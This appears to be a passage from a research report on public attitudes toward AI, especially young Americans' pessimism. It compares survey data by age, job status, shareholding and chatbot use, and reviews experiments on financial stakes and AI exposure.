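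People with the most immediate stake in the job market judged AI more harshly. Among unemployed workers, 41% said AI was having a negative effect on their line of work, compared with 27% of those with a job, according to Groundwork Collaborative. The survey included 224 people without a job, so a gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of them may have lost work to AI, and others may have blamed it for a long job search that had other causes.

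### Why 70% expect fewer jobs but only 30% fear for their own

In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 70% of adults expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were very or somewhat concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. A year earlier, the shares were 56% and 21%. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac called this gap the "Workforce Paradox" in 2025, and suggested in 2026 that people find it easier to predict a tougher job market than to imagine themselves losing out in it.

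White-collar workers (71%) and blue-collar workers (73%) were about as likely as everyone else to expect fewer opportunities. The contrast is therefore not explained by the fact that one question went to all adults and the other only to workers.

Workers can consistently expect AI to reduce the number of jobs and still expect to keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in twenty, everyone who predicted fewer jobs would be right, and so would the 95% of workers who expected to keep theirs. In that case, the 30% who fear for their jobs would outnumber the 5% who lost them. American payroll records for exposed occupations also fit fairly well with the view of workers who feel safe themselves but expect newcomers to struggle.

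Gen Z is the most pessimistic generation about job opportunities but is less worried than average about its current jobs. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 21% of Gen Z workers used AI to do their jobs, compared with 37% of millennials and 39% of Gen X. Many young people work in shops, restaurants and warehouses while they study or look for something better. A student who serves coffee may be sure that AI will not take that job but much less sure about the accounting career she is training for.

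Fear for a current job cannot explain most of the public's negativity about AI. About 63% of adults had a job, and 30% of those workers feared for theirs, which is about 19% of all adults. But 55% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in daily life. Even if every worker who feared for their job were in that 55%, about two thirds of the pessimists would have some other reason.

The workers who feel most threatened by AI are not always the most negative about it. White-collar workers were more likely than blue-collar workers to fear for their own jobs (32% against 22%), but also more likely to expect AI to do more good than harm in daily life (43% against 32%). Both differences are only slightly larger than the likely margin of error. White-collar workers also use AI far more at work (49% against 18%), and may value its help while worrying about its future effects.

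Self-interest covers more people if it includes the jobs of others in their household. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) reports a June Ipsos poll in which 53% feared that AI could put them or someone in their household out of work. If each of two workers in a household has a 30% chance of being worried, independently of the other, there is a 51% chance that at least one is worried. The two polls are therefore reasonably consistent, although worries within a family are unlikely to be independent.

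But Reuters found that this fear was spread fairly evenly across ages, so it would help explain why Americans in general are negative about AI, though not why young people have become more negative.

### Investors and executives

Institutional investors and company directors have a much larger financial stake in AI than most people. Just Capital, a non-profit that studies how the public wants companies to behave, surveyed both groups and the public in autumn 2025 and again in January 2026. Just Capital's *Spring 2026 American Public, Investor, and Corporate Leader Perspectives on Responsible AI* (2026) gives the share in each group who expected AI to be a net positive for society within five years:

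| Group | Autumn 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | 80% | 94% |
| Corporate leaders | 93% | 90% |
| Public | 58% | 66% |

The differences between the groups are too large to be due to chance, even though the January survey included only 100 investors and 103 corporate leaders. The changes over time are less reliable because the autumn investors were members of the Robin Hood Foundation, a New York anti-poverty charity, and people attending an event, while the January investors were investment professionals recruited by a research company.

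The public sample also changed in January, when it left out people who neither used AI nor had any interest in it, about 28% of those contacted. If 37% of those left out had called AI a net positive, the figure for the whole public would have been 58%, the same as in autumn. The apparent rise in optimism may therefore come entirely from this exclusion.

The investors Just Capital surveyed were optimistic even though three quarters of them thought AI would have a negative effect on unemployment, compared with 57% of the public. When asked for the most likely effect on the workforce over the next two to three years, 68% of investors and 30% of the public chose fewer entry-level positions with higher skill requirements. Another 10% of investors and 30% of the public chose large-scale job losses.

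Investors and young people disagree about AI even though they agree about first jobs. Their different stakes could explain this, because investors do not need those jobs and their portfolios may benefit from lower wage bills. Another possible explanation is that investors believe economic growth will make up for the losses, since people who believe this are more likely to become AI investors.

Executives also report better experiences with AI. About 90% of the corporate leaders said AI had improved their productivity, compared with 52% of the public, and 61% said it had improved their job satisfaction, compared with 42% of the public. Executives can usually choose which tasks to give to AI, while junior employees often cannot, so a person's position may affect their opinion of AI through daily work as well as through money.

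### AI experts

*How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 American adults with those of 1,013 AI experts. Pew recruited the experts from authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences in 2023 and 2024, and surveyed both groups in the second half of 2024.

| Answer | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
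| AI will harm them personally | 15% | 43% |
| Positive effect on the United States over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| Fewer jobs over 20 years | 39% | 64% |

A third of the public did not know whether AI would benefit or harm them. Among those with an opinion, 84% of experts and 36% of the public expected to benefit. The experts were also more optimistic about AI's effect on themselves than on the country, as the stake argument predicts for people whose skills are in demand.

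In the appendices to Pew Research Center (2025), 57% of experts under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, about the same as the 54% of experts aged 45 and over. Among the general public, 21% of under-30s did. The young experts probably own few shares, and 40% of all the experts surveyed were students. If money explains their optimism, it is the money they expect to earn. Young people with few assets can evidently be enthusiastic about AI if they have a promising place in the industry.

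But experts differ from other people in more than their prospects. They know more about the technology, which may make them less afraid of it. They also chose the field, and few people spend years working on something they expect to be a disaster. Conference speakers may be more enthusiastic than colleagues who left the field. Only 12% of the people Pew tried to reach completed the survey, so those who answered may not be typical even of conference speakers.

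Some of the experts' answers seem to reflect knowledge more than optimism. Experts were nearly twice as likely as the public to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), and about as likely as the public to expect fewer for cashiers. They were also slightly more likely to be highly concerned about AI giving people inaccurate information (70% against 66%). A general bias in favour of AI would not produce these results, although it is easier for experts to be realistic about driving jobs because those jobs are not their own.

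Comparing experts with each other reduces the differences in knowledge. Among experts at private companies, 63% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 55% at universities. This fits the argument that a financial stake makes people more favorable to AI, since company employees are more likely to hold shares in AI firms, but the gap is barely larger than the margin of error that a random sample of this size would have. The two groups differed more in their opinions of business. McClain and colleagues found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies.

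Gender mattered far more than employer. Among experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. Women were also less likely to expect a personal benefit (64% against 81%), which may explain part of the gap. But many of the women who expected to benefit personally did not expect the country to benefit, so expertise and a personal stake are not enough to make people optimistic about AI's effect on society.

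### Shareholders

The University of Michigan's monthly consumer survey shows that people who own a lot of shares feel better about the economy. Marketplace (2025) reported that in November 2025 sentiment fell among people of nearly every age, income and political affiliation, but improved among the third of stock owners with the largest holdings. *Sentiment stagnates, wealth gaps grow* (University of Michigan, 2026) reported that by February 2026 the sentiment of the wealthiest consumers was more than 30% higher than that of people without shares.

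The index measures how people see their own finances and business conditions, so it doesn't show what they think of AI. A shareholder can be pleased with both and still think that AI will be bad for society. AI has affected the index only indirectly, by driving up the value of shareholders' stocks.

In the University of Michigan's *What Americans are telling economists about AI, inflation and the economy* (July 2026), the survey's director, Joanne Hsu, said that about 13% of consumers brought up AI unprompted in open-ended comments, up from almost none a year before. Some expected it to help the economy and their investments. Others thought it would eliminate jobs, make it harder for young people to find work or use too much energy. Hsu did not say whether the hopeful comments came mainly from shareholders.

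Falling share prices in the autumn provided a partial test. Ehsan (2026), in *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says*, reports that sentiment among the largest stockholders fell by 5% in the preliminary November survey, while poorer households became more upbeat. The interviews ended on 2 November, three days before the steepest one-day fall in share prices. A monthly change in the index must reach 4.8 points to be statistically significant for the whole sample, and would have to reach about 8 for a third of it. If the largest stockholders' index stood at 60, a 5% fall would be about 3 points, which could easily be chance.

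None of these surveys compares shareholders' views of AI with those of other people the same age. That comparison would be the most direct test of the financial half of the stake argument, and would require little more than adding a question about shares and retirement accounts to an existing poll. A pollster would need roughly 400 people who own shares and 400 who do not, or somewhat more after weighting, to have a good chance of detecting a ten-point difference within one age group. Neither group should be hard to find, since about half of both young and older households have a retirement account.

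## Experiments that give people a stake, a tool or a message

Even a poll that compared shareholders with other people of the same age could not show that owning shares makes people more hopeful about AI, because people choose whether to buy shares. Someone who is already optimistic that AI will transform the economy may buy technology shares for that reason. VoxEU's *How financial markets shape social values and political views* adds that people with higher incomes or more trust in free markets may be more likely to invest, and either trait could also make them view AI more favorably.

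Comparing the opinions of shareholders and non-shareholders can be misleading. In a hypothetical population of 1,000 people, 300 are optimistic about AI, and owning shares has no effect on anyone's opinion. If 60% of the optimists and 40% of the others own shares, 39% of shareholders are optimistic, compared with 22% of non-shareholders. The 17-point gap arises entirely because optimists were more likely to invest.

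If a researcher tossed a coin for each person and gave shares to those who got heads, about 30% of each group would be optimistic at the start. Any later difference too large to be due to chance would come from the shares. Adjusting a poll for income and education removes only differences that the pollster measured, but a coin toss also evens out unmeasured ones, such as temperament and trust.

The two leading experiments on financial stakes used this method, but neither had anything to do with AI.

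### Shares for Israeli voters

*Valuing Peace* (Jha and Shayo, 2018; final version in *Econometrica*, 2019) describes the first experiment that randomly gave people financial assets to trade and tracked their political views. About six weeks before Israel's March 2015 election, Jha and Shayo assigned 1,036 Jewish Israeli voters to a treatment group and 309 to a control group. The treatment group received either Israeli or Palestinian shares or a voucher to buy shares, worth about $50 or $100. For up to seven weeks, they could buy or sell a tenth of their holding each week, and they lost that tenth if they entered no decision. They received no political messages.

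In the control group, 36% voted for right-wing parties, which were sceptical of peace negotiations, and 25% for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart them. The treatment lowered the right's share by 4 to 5 percentage points and raised the left's by 4 to 6. A simple comparison of two groups this size would have a margin of error of 5 or 6 points, about as large as the effects. Jha and Shayo made the comparison more precise by recording how each person had voted in 2013 and balancing the groups on that vote.

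They also tried to keep participants from giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. The political questions came in separate, anonymous surveys, among more than a hundred that panel members received in those two months. When Jha and Shayo asked the 840 people who had taken up the assets what researchers could learn from the study, one mentioned the election and seven mentioned politics in some other way.

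### £50 to invest in England

In *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021), Margalit and Shayo ran a similar experiment with 2,700 adults in England, 60% of whom had never invested in shares. They picked 1,560 people at random to receive £50 to invest over six weeks. The main group traded real shares in companies such as Apple and Rolls-Royce. To find out which part of the experience mattered, they had another group trade with pretend money and a third trade assets whose value followed the results of American sports teams.

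Participants who traded real shares with real money moved to the right on questions about inequality, redistribution and the role of luck in success. The shift was 11–14% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. About a quarter of the control group supported letting people invest their national insurance savings in the stock market, and support was about 7.5 points higher among those who traded shares. Their views on spending on unemployment assistance did not change. Sports assets had a smaller effect that could be due to chance, and pretend money had no detectable effect.

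### Whether the money or the learning mattered

Neither experiment fits the idea that people simply support whatever raises the value of their shares. In Israel, about a third of the treatment group had to give up their assets before the election, so they had nothing left to gain from the result. The treatment still affected their votes at least as much as it affected the votes of people who kept their assets. Assets worth $50 had nearly the same effect as assets worth $100. In England, people's attitudes shifted by about the same amount however well their investments performed.

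Participants seem to have changed their minds because of what they learned. The Israelis in the treatment group were more likely to follow financial news and to know how the market had performed, and they predicted better economic results from a peace agreement. The English investors became more confident that ordinary people could invest successfully. But people who traded with pretend money could have learned much the same things, and their attitudes did not measurably change. Perhaps people pay close attention only when they can lose real money. That explanation is uncertain, because finding an effect in one group but not in the other does not prove that the two groups differ.

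The result most relevant to AI is that a small stake can change political attitudes within weeks, and in both countries the change was still visible a year later. The direction is harder to predict, because investing moved Israelis to the left on peace and English people to the right on economics. A young person who followed AI companies for six weeks might notice their growing profits, their customers cutting junior jobs, or both.

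If learning is what matters, young people's small shareholdings are a weak explanation for the age gap. Having any money in the market would matter more than the amount, and young and old hardly differ in whether they have any invested. Even if ownership were 20 points higher among older people and made owners five points more optimistic, the resulting age gap would be only one point. That estimate could be too low if older people watch their accounts more closely. Participants in both experiments had to think about their investments repeatedly, while many young workers never look at the retirement plan their employer enrolled them in.

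### Half an hour with ChatGPT

*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) gave people experience of generative AI instead of a financial stake. In July 2023, the researchers recruited 1,041 working-age British adults who already had ChatGPT accounts. Everyone did three writing and reading tasks: improving a rude email about a workplace dispute, judging two opposing texts on a universal basic income, and answering questions about a difficult passage. The researchers encouraged 504 randomly chosen participants to use ChatGPT and told the other 537 not to. The whole survey took about 28 minutes.

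The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement afterwards, or thought it likely to happen to them within five years. The margins of error are calculated from the study's standard errors.

| Statement | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Change (points) | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I will lose my job because others have better technological skills | 9.2 | 9.4 | +0.2 | ±3.5 |
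| Software, AI or a robot will replace my job | 19.1 | 16.4 | −2.7 | ±4.7 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7 | 70.5 | +8.8 | ±5.7 |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9 | 56.4 | +7.5 | ±6.1 |
| Government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6 | 58.3 | −8.3 | ±5.9 |
| AI is a serious threat to humanity | 48.8 | 38.6 | −10.2 | ±6.1 |

Attitudes improved, although Haslberger and colleagues had predicted that seeing what ChatGPT could do would make people fear for their jobs and turn against AI. Fear of job loss stayed about the same, so reduced fear does not explain the improvement. People did expect to benefit more personally from AI, even though nobody's job or savings had changed, so their expectations evidently depend partly on whether they have just found it useful.

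The results also differed by education. Among people without a degree, about 6% of the control group expected to lose their job to someone better with technology, compared with 14% of those who used ChatGPT. Among graduates, the share was slightly lower with ChatGPT than without. The study compared many subgroups, so this difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

People who used ChatGPT also became somewhat more supportive of government training programmes and placed themselves about a third of a point further left on an 11-point scale. Haslberger and colleagues call this a sociotropic response, because people who felt safe still wanted help for others. The second task is another possible cause, because people who asked ChatGPT to assess arguments about a basic income read its response just before answering questions about welfare policy.

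The study found no clear difference in the effect on attitudes to AI between people over 45 and younger people, but the margin of error on that comparison is about 14 points for most of the questions, so the study could have missed a large difference. The sample was also two thirds male, and nearly four fifths had a degree. University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) cautions that the experiment took place when few workplaces had adopted generative AI tools, and that people may feel more at risk as AI becomes more powerful. A junior programmer, for example, may feel more threatened by an agent that does a day's programming than by a 2023 chatbot that improved an email.

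### Messages about jobs and the environment

Information experiments change what people are told but not their jobs or savings, so any effect on opinion must come from beliefs. In *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022), the political scientist Baobao Zhang gave Americans information about the risk of automation, either in general or for their own job. According to Haslberger and colleagues, the information changed people's beliefs about the risk but not their policy preferences. This is a problem for the stake argument, because people who learn that they have more to lose should want more protection.

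A newer experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025) had more effect. It showed workers a video of a language model doing the most frequent core task of their own occupation, according to *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). The video affected support for AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Watching software do one's own work may be more persuasive than reading a statistic, or the technology may have become more threatening since Zhang's studies.

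Battiston and colleagues tested broader political messages on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Participants read either an invented politician's optimistic, pessimistic or balanced statement about automation and AI, or no statement. The pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, raised support for political intervention by 6.7 points, from about 64%. It also raised the share who mentioned job losses when explaining their view by 12.1 points. The optimistic statement lowered these figures by 2.6 and 2.9 points, respectively.

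These results make it plausible that alarming forecasts have contributed to the change in mood, since a few paragraphs were enough to make people think more about job losses. They do not explain why forecasts would affect young people more. The messages also did not make people more active. Participants who read the optimistic or balanced statement were about three points less willing to sign a petition than those who read nothing, and only about 3% of the whole sample signed one.

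A message can also damage AI's reputation without mentioning work or money. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans a short positive text about how AI could save energy in buildings, a short negative text about how much electricity AI consumes, or no text. Participants then rated AI's effects from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive).

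| Outcome | Effect of positive text (points) | Effect of negative text (points) |
|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the environment | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| AI's effect on humanity | +1.8 (could be chance) | −10.5 |
| AI's effect on one's own life | +3.3 (could be chance) | −5.7 |
| AI's effect on one's own work | −2.3 (could be chance) | −5.7 |
| Own future use of AI | −0.6 (could be chance) | −9.3 |

The negative text made people think worse of AI's effect on humanity, even though the text did not discuss that subject. Its effects on views about people's own lives and work are less certain, because they are statistically significant only after adjusting for participants' other characteristics. The positive text had no such wider effect, but Brodeur and colleagues point out that the two texts were not exact opposites. The positive one was about energy-saving technology in buildings, while the negative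 one was about AI in general.

This is some of the best evidence for an explanation that does not depend on stakes. Young Americans worry more than older ones about data centres' effect on the environment, and environmental worries can evidently make people more pessimistic about AI as a whole. How much of the age gap this explains is unknown, because Brodeur and colleagues measured reactions right after participants read a text, and the effect may be smaller after a month of other news.

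### Telling people who gains

An information experiment can test the stake argument only if it varies who benefits from AI, not just whether AI sounds good or bad. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues (2024) did this for automation in *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*. In March 2022, before ChatGPT was released, they surveyed about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, Britain and the United States and asked them to judge a manufacturer that was introducing new technology. Most participants saw four tables, each with a random combination of changes in prices, in the number of high- and low-skilled jobs, and in pay.

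The product's price affected people's judgments most. When the technology halved the price, they rated the firm's decision 3.52 on a five-point fairness scale, compared with 3.19 when the price stayed the same. They also disliked job losses and pay cuts for low-skilled workers, but higher pay for high-skilled workers made no difference. Other participants, who read only about the job losses and pay cuts, gave an average rating of 3.23. Those who read a vague description of gains and losses gave a higher rating (3.68) than those who saw exact figures (3.37). None of this affected which government policies people preferred.

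The appeal of lower prices does not explain an age gap, but the results suggest that AI companies might win more approval by offering visible savings than by promising well-paid new jobs. However, people can think a made-up company's decision is fair without expecting AI to be good for them, and nobody in the experiment received the lower price.

Magistro and others later tested the effect of uncertainty about jobs. PsyPost's *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds* reports that 3,049 Americans and Canadians read about a company adopting generative AI. The description included a randomly chosen probability that the change would benefit the company's workforce overall. The Brighter Side's *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* says this probability ranged from 30% to 100%. Support fell as the probability fell, and fell more among women. Northeastern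 Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports that men and women were about equally supportive when job gains were certain.

This fits the idea that uncertainty about future earnings can make young people pessimistic even if they expect no loss on average. However, lowering the chance of a gain from 100% to 30% lowers the expected gain as well as making it less certain. To separate these effects, researchers would have to compare a certain small gain with a gamble that is worth the same on average.

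Newer studies come closer to testing the stake argument. In June, Bottan and Preuss (2026) registered an experiment, *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, with 1,500 planned participants. One group watches a video about technologies that replace workers, another watches one about technologies that make workers more productive, and a control group watches one about an unrelated economic theory. Separately, half of all participants read that AI may raise the returns to assets such as shares and data centres, which mostly belong to wealthier households.

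The videos could show whether beliefs about labour affect what people expect for themselves. The information about wealth cannot show a similar effect, because participants read it after answering the questions about their personal expectations and just before those on inequality and taxing capital. *The Microfoundations of Economic Attitudes in the Age of AI*, a paper for a conference in April 2026, uses a more personal message, correcting people's beliefs about how likely automation is to affect their own job to see whether their economic anxiety changes. If the stake argument is right, people who learn that their job is safer than they thought should become less anxious, and young people whose jobs are at higher risk should become more anxious.

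### The fall in share prices in autumn 2026

People's stakes sometimes change without an experiment. On 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, fell by 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. Reuters attributed the sell-off to worries about financing, about the returns on AI spending and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the building of data centres. If a financial stake makes people optimistic, shareholders' views of AI should have worsened more than those of people without shares.

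The test compares the change in optimism among shareholders with the change among everyone else. Suppose alarming news about AI reached both groups, and optimism fell from 40% to 34% among shareholders and from 25% to 23% among people without shares. The two-point fall among people without shares is an estimate of the news's effect, and the other four points of the shareholders' fall would be due to owning shares. This assumes that the news would have affected both groups equally, although shareholders probably read more of it.

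None of the polls with separate figures for shareholders makes this comparison. The University of Michigan's preliminary November survey came too early, and its index does not measure opinion on AI. Just Capital surveys investors and the public separately every quarter, but its summer 2026 survey came before prices fell. A later one could provide a rough answer. If it included only 100 investors, as in January, the share who expect AI to be good for society would have to fall about eight points from January's 94% before chance could be ruled out as the cause.

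An ordinary poll would not do much better. With 500 shareholders and 500 other people before the fall, and the same numbers afterwards, the margin of error on the difference between the two groups' changes would be about eight points. Interviewing the same people twice would reduce that margin.

The losses were also modest for most people. If technology shares fell by 12% and everything else stayed flat, a retirement fund with 38% of its money in technology would lose about 4.6%. At 2022 balances, that is about $9,000 for the typical older household with a retirement account and about $900 for the typical young one. Many long-term investors were still well ahead, because the Nasdaq was still more than twice its level at the end of 2022.

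In the English experiment, the performance of people's investments had little effect on their attitudes. If AI shares work the same way, owning them could make people more optimistic about AI, and a fall in the share price might not make them less so. A poll that found no extra pessimism among shareholders after a fall would therefore count against the idea that people judge AI by the value of their portfolio, but not against the idea that investing changes how they think about it.

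### The missing experiment

The most direct test would be to give shares in AI companies to randomly chosen young adults and compare their views of AI with those of people who received nothing. Pew found that 20% of adults under 30 expected AI to have a positive effect on them. A rise to 25% would be similar in size to the effects on votes in Israel. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 95% confidence level, researchers would need the following number of people in each group:

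(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.20 × 0.80 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.05² ≈ 1,090

Giving $100 in shares to each of 1,090 people would cost $109,000, plus the cost of the surveys. Some people would not take part; in the Israeli study, 81% of those offered assets accepted them. At that rate, an average rise of five points among those who accepted would be only about four points across the whole group, and detecting that would take more than 1,600 people per group.

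Additional groups could show why any change happened:

| What people receive | What the group would help to show |
|---|---|
| $100 in AI company shares | The overall effect of a stake in AI |
| $100 in shares unrelated to AI | Whether any investing has the same effect |
| Pretend AI shares | Whether following the companies is enough without money |
| $100 in cash | Whether people are simply pleased to be given money |
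| Nothing | How views change without any gift |

Comparing these groups would take far more people than the basic test. If optimism reached 25% with AI shares and 23% with other shares, detecting the two-point difference would take more than 7,000 people in each group. Researchers with a smaller budget could instead follow the Israeli design and make half of the AI shareholders sell a few weeks before the final survey. If those people stayed optimistic after selling, their financial stake would not be the reason.

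The questions about AI should come in a separate survey that does not mention the shares, because people who have just received a gift may want to please whoever gave it. Participants should also start in different months, because if everyone began in October 2026, the experiment would measure the effect of owning AI shares during a sell-off.

Giving people shares would test only the effect of a financial stake, and most young people have a much larger stake in their future work. To test the effect of that stake, researchers could offer randomly chosen final-year students free insurance that pays $10,000 if they have not found work in their field within a year of graduating. If one in ten of 1,090 insured students made a claim, the payments would total about $1.1 million. If young people are negative about AI because they fear for their first job, the insured students should be more hopeful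 about its effect on themselves than their uninsured classmates. The insurance might not reduce worry among students who want the career for more than its salary.

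## How attitudes relate to using AI

Using ChatGPT for half an hour made British adults more positive about AI. Yet Americans under 30 are the age group most likely to use chatbots and also the most likely to expect AI to harm society. To explain how both can be true, this section starts with who uses AI and how much.

### Who uses AI

In February 2026, Gottfried and colleagues found that about half of American adults used chatbots, up from a third in the summer of 2024:

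| Age | Use chatbots, 2024 | Use chatbots, 2026 | Use them daily, 2026 | Use them for work, 2026 (employed only) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 55% | 66% | 31% | 41% |
| 30–49 | 41% | 61% | 34% | 43% |
| 50–64 | 25% | 42% | 19% | 29% |
| 65 and over | 12% | 23% | 7% | 18% |

In 2024 Pew asked people who had heard of chatbots whether they had "ever used" one, but in 2026 it asked whether people ever use them. Someone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up could answer yes to the first question and no to the second, so the true rise in use may be larger than the table shows.

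Under-30s are the most likely to use chatbots at all, but people aged 30 to 49 are at least as likely to use them daily and to use them for work. Use also grew less among under-30s than among people aged 30 to 64.

NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) covers AI in general and reports higher figures. In November 2025, 73% of people aged 18 to 29 used AI in their personal lives at least occasionally, up from 54% in April. Among people aged 60 and over, the share rose from 36% to 50%. NORC interviewed about 1,100 people each time, so the margin of error for each age group is six points or more.

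Estimates of how many young workers use AI on the job depend heavily on the question. The figure is 58% in NORC's survey, which counts any use of AI at the workplace, and 41% in Pew's, which counts only chatbots. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, it is 21% among Gen Z workers.

### Why users can be positive and the young negative

People who use AI more are much more positive about it. In NORC's November survey, 66% of daily users expected AI to make American society better over the next 20 years, compared with 50% of weekly users, 30% of occasional users and 19% of people who never used it. Occasional users were almost as likely as non-users to expect it to make society worse (63% versus 65%), so optimism seems to be linked to regular use rather than to simply having tried AI.

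If use were all that mattered, young people should be among the most optimistic. An invented example with 100 young and 100 old people shows why they need not be:

| | Young | Old | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 28 of 70 are negative (40%) | 4 of 20 are negative (20%) | 32 of 90 are negative (36%) |
| Non-users | 21 of 30 are negative (70%) | 32 of 80 are negative (40%) | 53 of 110 are negative (48%) |
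| Everyone | 49 of 100 are negative (49%) | 36 of 100 are negative (36%) | 85 of 200 are negative (43%) |

Users are less negative about generative AI than non-users, both overall and within each age group. Young people are still more negative than older people whether or not they use AI, so something other than use makes them more negative.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a probability-based survey of 1,320 American adults in June and July. Among heavy users, who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 29% expected it to have a negative effect on the country over ten years, compared with 40% of light users and 54% of non-users. But the share was higher among under-30s (47%) than among people aged 65 and over (30%).

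Of the under-30s, 37% were heavy users, 48% light users and 15% non-users. If the heavy, light and non-users among them had the same views as those groups nationally, 38% of under-30s would be negative (0.37 × 29 + 0.48 × 40 + 0.15 × 54). The same calculation gives 42% for people aged 65 and over, of whom 21% were heavy users, 45% light users and 34% non-users. Differences in use alone would therefore make the young about 4 points less negative than the old, but they are actually 17 points more negative. By this rough estimate, young people must be roughly 20 points more negative than older people with the same level of use.

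### What users are positive about

Annenberg also asked about particular effects of AI. The table gives the percentage who expected a negative one:

| AI's effect on | Heavy users | Non-users | 18–29 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The United States overall | 29 | 54 | 47 | 30 |
| Education and skills | 31 | 49 | 51 | 29 |
| The environment | 46 | 54 | 67 | 35 |
| Accuracy of online news and information | 49 | 57 | 63 | 43 |
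| Employment and jobs | 57 | 58 | 69 | 50 |
| Privacy and data security | 69 | 68 | 72 | 64 |

Heavy users are far less worried than non-users about education, but just as worried about jobs and privacy. On jobs, 14% of non-users were unsure, compared with 5% of heavy users. When unsure respondents are excluded, the share who are worried about jobs is about seven points higher among non-users, a difference that could be due to chance. One possible explanation for the contrast between education and jobs is that people can find out whether a chatbot helps them learn by using it, but can't find out that way how many people employers will hire.

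Young and old people differ by 19 points on jobs, while using AI makes almost no difference. That fits the idea that the young worry about jobs because of their position in the labour market. But the age gap is even wider on the environment, where the young have no special financial stake.

### Other groups that use chatbots as much as the young

Chatbot use is about as common among upper-income and Asian Americans as among young adults, but their expectations are quite different. These figures are from the same February survey, by Pew Research Center (2026):

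| Group | Use chatbots | Expect AI to be negative for themselves | Expect it to be positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages 18–29 | 66% | 37% | 20% |
| Upper income | 66% | 24% | 34% |
| Asian adults (English speakers) | 70% | 20% | 41% |
| All adults | 49% | 31% | 23% |

Heavier use of AI goes with more hopeful views among individuals and across income groups, but not across age groups. Young and upper-income adults both have plenty of experience with chatbots, but only upper-income adults have much money, so the stake argument predicts the contrast between them. Education or occupation could also explain it. Asian adults' high hopes persist after Pew accounts for gender, age, income and education.

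Women's recent experience also suggests that wider use does not bring a group's views closer to those of others. In 2024, chatbot use was 11 points higher among men than among women. By 2026 that gap had almost closed (50% of men and 47% of women), but women were still more likely to expect AI to be bad for them (33%, against 27% of men). Men are still more likely to use chatbots daily, which may account for part of the difference in expectations.

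### Whether use causes the better opinion

*Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (Rafe and Das, 2026) is mostly about transport, but in one part Rafe and Das tested whether demographic differences explain why users are more positive about AI. They analysed the answers of 4,538 people in Pew's August 2024 survey, who rated the effect they expected AI to have on the United States over 20 years on a five-point scale from very positive to very negative. Rafe and Das fitted an ordered logit model, which estimates how each trait shifts the odds of a more negative answer, and controlled for age, gender, race, education, income, region, urban or rural residence, and political ideology.

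The coefficient for using generative AI was −0.539, so users' odds of giving a more negative answer were about 0.58 times those of otherwise similar non-users. If a non-user had a 40% chance of expecting a negative effect, a similar user's chance would be about 28%. The coefficient for being a woman was nearly as large in the opposite direction (+0.472), so a woman who used AI was about as positive as a similar man who did not.

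Rafe and Das do not interpret this as an effect of using AI. People are more likely to take up AI if they are already optimistic about it, have jobs that expose them to it, or are good with digital technology. A single survey cannot separate these explanations from the possibility that using AI makes people optimistic. They also did not weight the answers to match the population, so the estimate describes the respondents better than Americans in general.

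The ChatGPT experiment makes it likely that at least part of the link between use and attitudes is causal, though it measured attitudes only minutes after people used the tool. Over a longer period, use does little to prevent opinion from worsening, since Gen Z's daily users also lost enthusiasm between 2025 and 2026. Pew's age groups show no sign that wider use improves or worsens opinion. From 2024 to 2026, chatbot use rose by 11 points among both the youngest and oldest adults, while concern rose by 16 points among the youngest and stayed the same among the oldest.

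### Whether young non-users are the firmest refusers

Numerator's *AI Consumer Trends 2026*, a market research company's survey of more than 5,000 consumers, found that 57% of Gen Z non-users were not open to adopting AI, compared with 32% of baby boomer non-users. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune article *3 reasons kids hate AI*, concluded from this widely repeated finding that older Americans are more open to AI than young ones, though the comparison covers only non-users.

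The percentages apply only to non-users, who are a minority of the young and a majority of older people. According to Pew Research Center's *Why don’t people use chatbots?* (2026), 34% of adults under 30 never use chatbots, compared with 58% of those aged 50 to 64 and 77% of those 65 and over. Boomers were about 61 to 80 years old at the time, so they fall into both of the older groups. Multiplying the figures gives the share of each generation who are firm refusers:

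- Gen Z: 57% of 34% is 19%.
- Boomers: 32% of 58% is 19%, and 32% of 77% is 25%.

About a fifth of young people and between a fifth and a quarter of older people refuse to use AI. These estimates are rough because they combine two surveys with different samples, and Numerator asked about AI tools in general while Pew asked about chatbots.

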